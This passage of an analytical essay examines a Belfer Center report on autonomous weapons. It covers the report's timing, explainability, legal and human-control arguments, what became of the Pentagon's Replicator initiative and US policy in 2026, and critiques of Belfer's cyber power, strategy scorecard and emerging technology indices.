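Other analysts are more optimistic about the timing. War on the Rocks' *Hellscape Taiwan* (2026) imagines an invasion in 2029 in which undersea vehicles and waves of cheap drones break up a Chinese fleet despite heavy jamming. The plan behind it calls for tens of thousands of autonomous systems. But a scenario cannot show that the weapons will be ready. The DETS estimate is not much better supported, since it rests on a list of technical obstacles and a comparison with driverless cars, whose developers were also too optimistic.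 Trials at sea under heavy jamming, with decoys and civilian ships present, would be better evidence for either date.

### Accuracy before explanation

The authors want the Pentagon to put accuracy and traceability ahead of explainability. A model is explainable if it can give reasons a human understands, and traceable if people can reconstruct and audit its data, design and actions. They argue that the neural networks these weapons need are too complex to explain their decisions, and that a simpler model would make more mistakes, which can kill civilians. They add that operators of Aegis and the Patriot missile defense system already often don't fully understand those systems' decisions.

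High accuracy in tests is a good guide to accuracy in war only if the test conditions resemble wartime ones. A model might learn to recognize Chinese destroyers by the harbor behind them, and then fail to recognize them at sea. Engineers who can see what a model relies on are more likely to catch this error, so explanations can also improve accuracy.

The report does not discuss a practical problem with traceability. A cheap weapon that explodes while out of contact may destroy its own record of the attack. Investigators could still examine its software and training data, but they might not be able to recover its sensor data.

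Engineers could help settle this by comparing explainable and unexplainable models on unfamiliar targets, to measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model explainable. They could also try to reconstruct the decisions of weapons lost in jammed exercises.

### Building the law into the weapon

A weapon out of contact would have to apply the law of armed conflict by itself. The authors discuss four principles:

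- Distinction: attack only military targets.
- Proportionality: do not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- Necessity: use force only for a legitimate military purpose.
- Precaution: take all feasible steps to spare civilians.

To teach these, engineers would run simulated attacks, and military lawyers and targeting specialists would judge the model's choices. The model would learn from their judgments, so the Pentagon's reading of the law would end up in every copy. For example, the Pentagon's manual counts only civilian harm that is expected and "not too remote". A weapon trained on that rule might leave out deaths that occur weeks after a strike on a power station. Commanders would add their own rules for each operation.

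This would make a legal mistake easier to correct, because engineers could fix it in all the weapons at once. But thousands of weapons could repeat the mistake before anyone noticed it.

The report uses a hypothetical strike on a Chinese command center in a city to show how hard the judgments are. A swarm would have a 90% chance of destroying the center and would cause 100 civilian casualties. Crewed aircraft would have a 60% chance and would cause 50 civilian casualties, but several pilots would be lost. If the civilian casualties occur whether or not the attack succeeds, the swarm causes about 111 for each command center destroyed and the aircraft about 83. The report leaves open whether the law would allow using the swarm to protect pilots at the expense of civilians.

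The 2025 report acknowledges that nobody can measure civilian harm and military advantage on the same scale, and it raises concerns about getting consistent decisions. It is wrong, however, that giving different outputs for identical inputs is "a defining feature of all AI systems", since a trained network can give the same answer every time. The harder problem, which Comiter described, is that small changes to the input can make the network give a wrong answer.

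The 2025 report predicts that the laws of war would be easier to follow at sea, because merchant ships would leave and most of the remaining vessels would be military, but its account of Chinese forces makes this doubtful. By 2019 China had at least 63 civilian ferries that could support military operations, and its maritime militia is hard to tell from a fishing fleet. A ferry carrying soldiers is a lawful target, but it can look the same as one carrying civilians.

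### The case for firmer human control

When the report came out, Pentagon policy did not ban fully autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that someone must approve each attack. The report praises the policy's openness and predicts that the president will make the final decision on using such a weapon. In 2016, when Rosenbach was his chief of staff, Ash Carter said there would "never be true autonomy" in the use of force.

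Many opponents want firmer rules. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for bans on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and for strict limits on the rest. The strongest argument against these weapons concerns responsibility. The law requires commanders to make judgments and answer for them, and a machine cannot be held responsible. Even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than a soldier, a commander could blame the software for a wrongful attack, while the engineers could say the commander was at fault.

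The report argues in response that people would still decide when to use the weapons and set their rules, that traceability would help hold leaders accountable, and that small warheads could reduce civilian harm. These arguments address the risk of error better than the problem of responsibility, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do is poorly placed to answer for it.

People who want firmer human control can still accept some autonomous weapons. A weapon that can attack only warships, in a small area and for a few hours, leaves most of the decision with the person who launches it. A level-five weapon that interprets intentions and changes its plans is much harder to predict. Trials cannot settle the moral question of whether a machine should decide to kill someone, but they could show whether the limited weapon performs nearly as well as a level-five weapon under jamming.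 If it does, most of the military argument for level five would disappear.

### An arms race that could favor China

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive buildup makes a rival feel less safe and build up in turn. The report predicts that Replicator will have this effect. China could respond with autonomous weapons, defenses against them, or more ordinary ships and missiles, and it has the factories to produce them cheaply. Hicks and Sherman agree about China's industrial strength in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), an insiders' history of Replicator, where they write that one Chinese company, DJI, had nearly monopolized the commercial market for small drones.

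The report recommends fielding the weapons rapidly and responsibly, so that they deter China without provoking it. This is unconvincing, because the report also predicts that China will react to a rapid buildup, and it does not propose negotiating limits. Its better argument is that China will probably make autonomous weapons central to its own operations anyway.

Chinese state television broadcast a segment on Replicator within days of its launch, according to Hicks and Sherman, but this shows only that Beijing was paying attention. Comparing Chinese procurement plans from before and after August 2023 would show whether Replicator changed what China bought.

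### What became of Replicator

Replicator's goal was to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025, two years after Hicks announced it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The armed services bought the systems while the Defense Innovation Unit coordinated the work. To save time, officials checked military needs, costs and factory capacity in parallel. The first phase cost about $1 billion over two years.

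Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025, write that they cannot say for sure whether the Pentagon met the goal. They cite a former Defense Innovation Unit official who said that hundreds of systems had arrived by June 2025 and that thousands more were on contract. Only two months remained, so the Pentagon probably missed its deadline. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favors military restraint, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some systems were unreliable, too expensive or unfinished, and that the Pentagon struggled to find software to command large numbers of different drones.

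In 2025 the Pentagon moved all of Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under US Special Operations Command, it told The Washington Times (2025). Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) describes this as the end of Replicator, while officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *'It's alive'* (2025) said it continued under a new name. The idea, at least, seems to have survived, judging by the group's funding. The group had $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much, according to Trimble in *Debrief*.

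The reorganization continued in July 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems, according to Williams (2026) in *Under new management*. On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone work together, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command needs authorization from Congress. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November memo set October 1, 2027, as the date for the command's first operational capability. The director of the Defense Innovation Unit took leave to run the project.

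A public count of the systems that arrived by August 2025, with results from tests under jamming, would show how well Replicator did. It might not settle the DETS argument, because the Pentagon had not disclosed the systems' level of autonomy when the report was written.

### New orders and a summit with China

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from governance first to adoption first. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The civil liberties group EPIC's *White House Publishes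 National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service".

The memorandum itself leaves the directive's requirement for human judgment in place, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do that with a weapon that is out of contact, so a strict reading would rule out the weapons that DETS wants. The Pentagon could instead read "corrective action" to include fixing the software between missions. The updated directive could settle the matter by specifying how controllability applies under jamming and whether senior officials must still review each new weapon.

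Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

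The agreement would forbid the weapons that Rosenbach, Lee and Russell call necessary if "involved" means that a person approves each attack, but it would forbid almost nothing if the word only means that a person decides to launch the weapons. A written agreement that defined the word would settle which meaning the two leaders intended.

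## How Belfer ranks countries in cyber power and emerging technology

Whether an arms race would favor China depends partly on how strong China is in the technologies involved, and Belfer researchers have tried several times to measure countries' strength in such technologies. The National Cyber Power Index, which predates DETS and was published in 2020 and 2022, ranks countries by what they do with hacking, surveillance and other digital tools. In 2025 DETS published a comparison of national cybersecurity strategies and then an index of five technologies, including AI. Each index is a composite that puts many indicators on a common scale, weights them and adds them into a single score.

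### How the National Cyber Power Index works

Rosenbach, then Belfer's co-director, wrote a note to readers for each edition. In CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber power is neck-and-neck with US, Harvard research finds*, he recalled that US officials always talked about a "big four" of Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. He thought this grouping was too simple and led to bad policy.

A primer published earlier in 2020, the Belfer Center's *Reconceptualizing Cyber Power*, defines cyber power as a country's ability to pursue its objectives using cyber means. Its researchers studied national strategies and state-sponsored operations since 2005, and inferred eight objectives. Voo, Hemani and colleagues (2020), in *National Cyber Power Index 2020*, found enough data to score 30 countries on seven of them:

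- watching domestic groups
- strengthening national cyber defenses
- controlling the information environment
- collecting foreign intelligence
- commercial gain and the growth of domestic industry
- destroying or disabling an adversary's infrastructure
- shaping international cyber norms and technical standards

The eighth, amassing wealth through ransomware and similar theft, joined the index in 2022.

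For each objective, the researchers score capability and intent separately. They measure capability from public data, using 27 indicators in 2020 and 29 in 2022, such as the number of military cyber staff and the number of computers with malware. Some indicators count toward several objectives, and a few raise the score for one while lowering it for another. For example, a large online population raises the surveillance score because it is easier for the government to monitor, but lowers the defense score because it gives attackers more targets. The researchers assess intent from national strategies, military documents, officials' statements and cyberattacks that others have attributed to the state.

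To put the capability indicators on one scale, the researchers use min-max normalization. The lowest country gets 0, the highest gets 1, and the rest fall in between in proportion. They then average the indicators for each objective, multiply by intent and add up the results:

Cyber power = the sum, over all objectives, of intent × average capability

A country with a capability of 60 out of 100 and an intent of 0.5 therefore scores 30 for that objective. A country with an intent of zero scores zero, however capable it is. This is a reasonable way to measure what states are trying to do now, but it is less useful to a defense ministry, which also has to worry about what a rival could do if its intentions changed.

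| Rank | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States |
| 2 | China | China |
| 3 | United Kingdom | Russia |
| 4 | Russia | United Kingdom |
| 5 | Netherlands | Australia |
| 6 | France | Netherlands |
| 7 | Germany | South Korea |
| 8 | Canada | Vietnam |
| 9 | Japan | France |
| 10 | Australia | Iran |

### Why the ranks moved

Most of the big changes in the second edition have little to do with new capabilities. In *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, Voo, Hemani and Cassidy (2022) report that Vietnam rose from 20th to 8th and South Korea from 16th to 7th because their intent increased, while their capabilities stayed about the same. Russia passed the United Kingdom largely because more of its operations for commercial gain and destruction had become public.

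Only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran scored on the new objective, because the capability measure counts known state attacks carried out for money. This helped Iran climb from 22nd to 10th overall. Several well-known ransomware groups reportedly operate from Russia, but it scored nothing on the objective because the index leaves out criminal groups and Moscow does not declare theft as a goal.

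The oddest change is in China's defensive capability, which ranked first of the 30 countries in 2020 and near the bottom in 2022. China's defenses are unlikely to have collapsed in two years, so the change probably reflects different indicators and data. In a note to the 2022 edition, Rosenbach warns readers to treat it as a snapshot and explains that a country can fall in the ranking without becoming weaker. This is sensible advice, but it means the two editions can't show which countries are catching up with others, the thing a defense planner would most want to know.

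Secrecy also distorts the ranking. Israel came 11th in 2020 and 19th in 2022, though commentators often put it near the top. In the first edition, Voo and colleagues called Israel's capability score an anomaly and noted that the country runs much of its cyber program covertly. Undetected operations don't raise a country's score, so a country that hides its operations well can rank lower than its capabilities warrant.

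### Criticism of the cyber index

The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the first edition in *Ranking National Cyber Power* (Schneier on Security, 2020), but said people should argue about its criteria and methodology. He later commented on drafts of the second edition.

At workshops Belfer held between the editions, experts objected that the index gave crude and sophisticated attacks the same credit. Voo and colleagues accepted this, but replied that public data do not show how complex an attack was and that a simple attack is sometimes enough to achieve an objective. They did add a second database of attacks, covering incidents that cost more than $1 million.

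Emilio Iasiello, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, called the measurement of cyber power "purely a subjective exercise" when writing about a rival ranking by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The Washington Post newsletter The Cybersecurity 202 quoted him in *Ranking the top players in cyberspace*, which covered the 2022 edition of Belfer's index. Lauren Zabierek, who ran Belfer's Cyber Project, told the newsletter that the index was "better than nothing".

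This is true of the separate scores for each objective, which can show that a country is strong in intelligence and weak in defense, but it is less clearly true of the overall rank. Israel's 19th place, for example, would mislead an official who took it at face value.

### The Cybersecurity Strategy Scorecard

DETS later published one of the better arguments against this kind of ranking in the Belfer Center's *Cybersecurity Strategy Scorecard* (March 2025). The foreword presents the National Cyber Power Index as earlier work in the same line, but the *Scorecard* includes that index among the existing benchmarks it criticizes. It argues that single scores rest on arbitrary weights and treat very different policies as interchangeable. Its best example is a United Nations index in which Egypt scores 100 out of 100 and Japan 97.58.

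The scorecard therefore gives no overall number. It compares the written strategies of Australia, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States on 70 criteria, and grades each country as leading, meeting the bar or lagging relative to the other six. The criteria fall into five categories:

- protecting people and infrastructure
- generating capacity, such as a trained workforce
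- building partnerships
- codifying roles and responsibilities
- communicating clear policy

The researchers also interviewed about three dozen people, most of them current or former cyber officials.

The US strategy got the highest marks, though it did badly on protecting individuals and their data. Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom also did well. Germany's strategy is detailed but lacks a strong overall vision. South Korea's has a clear vision, focused on North Korea, but too little detail. Most of the seven strategies neglect small businesses and vulnerable people, and few consider how to give companies incentives to invest in security.

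The scorecard grades strategy documents. The Belfer Center acknowledges that the scorecard does not assess how well a government carried out its strategy or how secure the country is, so a government could improve its grade just by writing a better document.

### The Critical and Emerging Technologies Index

Three months later DETS published its own single-score index. The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) ranks 25 countries in AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. It also scores "Europe", defined as France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom combined. An online dashboard lets readers change the weights.

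The index has 48 pillars, each a weighted component of a sector score, such as computing power within AI. More than 3,375 data points feed into them. The researchers put each measure on a scale from 0 to 1 with the same min-max method:

Normalized value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Belfer illustrates its scoring with an imaginary country's biotechnology workforce. The country averages 150 good publications across five fields, against 2,374.1 for the leader, which gives 0.063. It has 10,000 employees in top companies, against the leader's 814,408, which gives 0.012. The average of the two is 0.038. Dividing that by 0.93, the highest average of any country, gives a pillar score of 0.041.

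The researchers then multiply each pillar score by 100 and by the pillar's weight, and add the results to get a sector score. Finally, they weight the five sectors based on their ratings of each technology, from one to five, on six criteria: geopolitical significance, influence on other systems, contribution to GDP, military as well as civilian use, supply chain risk and time to maturity. The ratings are judgments, and the researchers call the weights provisional.

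The table works through their example of a whole country, and then swaps the weights of AI and semiconductors.

| Sector | Weight | Example score | Contribution | Contribution after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 35% | 8.20 | 2.870 | 2.050 |
| AI | 25% | 3.75 | 0.938 | 1.313 |
| Biotechnology | 20% | 5.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Space | 15% | 4.50 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Quantum | 5% | 3.70 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
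| Total | | | 5.67 | 5.22 |

The country loses about 8% of its score without any change in its technology. In the real ranking, the United States leads all five sectors, so it would stay first under any sector weights. Lower positions depend more on the weights. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rank third, fourth and seventh, and all three are strong in semiconductors, the sector with the largest weight. Giving AI more weight would probably move some of them down.

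China comes second overall, with about three-quarters of the US score, and Europe as a whole has roughly half. The US lead over China is narrowest in biotechnology, where Rosenbach and colleagues think China has its most immediate chance to overtake the United States.

Belfer's researchers attribute the American lead to money, skilled people and a decentralized system in which universities, start-ups and agencies can try things without central approval. They also warn that cuts to research funding and fights with universities endanger that lead. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the researchers' wider knowledge rather than the index, which measures how much a country has but not why.

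### What goes into the AI score

The AI score has eight pillars, each with a proxy, something countable that stands in for what the researchers want to know.

| Pillar | Weight | What the index counts |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Private investment in AI |
| Human capital | 20% | AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15% | Notable machine-learning models |
| Computing power | 15% | Ranked supercomputers |
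| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband subscriptions per person |
| Accuracy of top models | 10% | How often a country's best language models beat others in tests |
| Global player | 2.5% | Part in AI summits, safety commitments and international initiatives |
| Regulatory | 2.5% | AI-related laws passed from 2016 to 2023 |

The researchers made one adjustment for China, adding $2.16 billion to its investment figure from the partly private funds through which its government steers money into AI.

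The United States is well ahead in AI, with China and Europe roughly tied for second. The United States dominates in money, computing power and algorithms, while China leads in human capital and data. Europe has plenty of researchers but trails in algorithms, computing power and investment. The report cites two Chinese releases from 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, as evidence that the American lead may be more fragile than assumed.

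In late 2026, the United States' first place still looked right. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models, and Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first that November. The tie for second between China and Europe looked outdated. The best models that anyone can download were Chinese, some months behind the leading American models, and no European company led in either category.

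China had also gained American users for its AI models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by The Record in November 2026, described a congressional report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using Chinese models. The companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good enough. None of the index's pillars measures who uses a country's models, though dependence on a rival's technology is a large part of what the researchers mean by power.

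### How much the proxies distort

Rosenbach and colleagues admit several of the problems themselves. Publication data miss much of the work of company laboratories, which produce more and more of the breakthroughs. Supercomputer rankings leave out most of the computing power that companies use for AI. The United Arab Emirates, for example, controls a lot of it through the company G42, but little of this shows up in the index. Most of the data are from 2023, so DeepSeek's R1 appears in the report's text but could not have affected China's score.

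Other proxies are weaker than the report suggests. The number of internet users in a country is a poor measure of the data its companies can train on, since much of the web is open to developers anywhere. The regulatory pillar is meant to measure laws that help AI develop, but it counts any AI-related law, including those that hold developers back. Europe could therefore raise its score by passing more of the rules that the researchers criticize for making large models harder to train.

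A pillar with a small weight can also add a lot to a country's score. In the report's example of an AI score, an imaginary country gets 6.10 out of 100. The global player pillar has a weight of only 2.5%, but it contributes 1.35 of those points, which is more than a fifth of the total and more than algorithms and data contribute together. Diplomacy can make up a large share of a weak country's score because any country can attend a summit, while very few can come close to American investment.

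Min-max scaling also makes a country's score depend on the leader's total. If a country has 20 notable models, the leader has 80 and the lowest has none, the country scores 0.25. If the leader then doubles its total, the country's score halves to 0.125, even though it still has 20 models. A country's score could therefore fall in a future edition even if its own technology improved.

Missing data are a problem mainly for poorer or more secretive countries. The researchers filled gaps with estimates based on figures such as GDP and population, so the index partly assumes the link between wealth and technology that it appears to show. The index does not show Singapore in any segment of the semiconductor supply chain, although its factories produce about 10% of the world's chip exports by value. The main source grouped Singapore with other countries, and foreign companies own many of the factories.

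Still, readers can find these faults because the researchers published their weights, sources and formulas. Someone who claims that China has overtaken the United States, or is nowhere near it, usually offers much less to check. The dashboard also helps, because readers can change the weights and see within a minute whether a conclusion still holds. But changing the weights cannot fix a bad proxy. If a reader distrusts the supercomputer count and reduces its weight to zero, the ranking no longer includes any measure of computing power.

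### What the index leaves out about military AI

The AI score contains nothing about armed forces. The report lists security among the pillars common to all sectors, but the AI sector has no security pillar. The space sector has one, which makes up 15% of its score and counts military satellites, anti-satellite weapons, lasers and jamming equipment. A security pillar for AI might measure how many autonomous systems military units have received, how long those systems take to go from a successful test to regular use, and how many soldiers are trained to use them.

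Ukraine ranks 24th of the 25 countries overall, ahead of only North Korea, yet few armies have more experience using drones under heavy jamming. A country can score poorly on investment and publications and still be quick to turn commercial technology into weapons. The Pentagon's trouble getting working drones from Replicator suggests that a country that scores well can also be slow to do so.

A military pillar would have the same problem as the cyber index, because governments hide many of their capabilities. The United States publishes more about its defense budgets and debates its failures more openly than China does. An index built on public counts could therefore overstate the American lead because American programs are easier to see.
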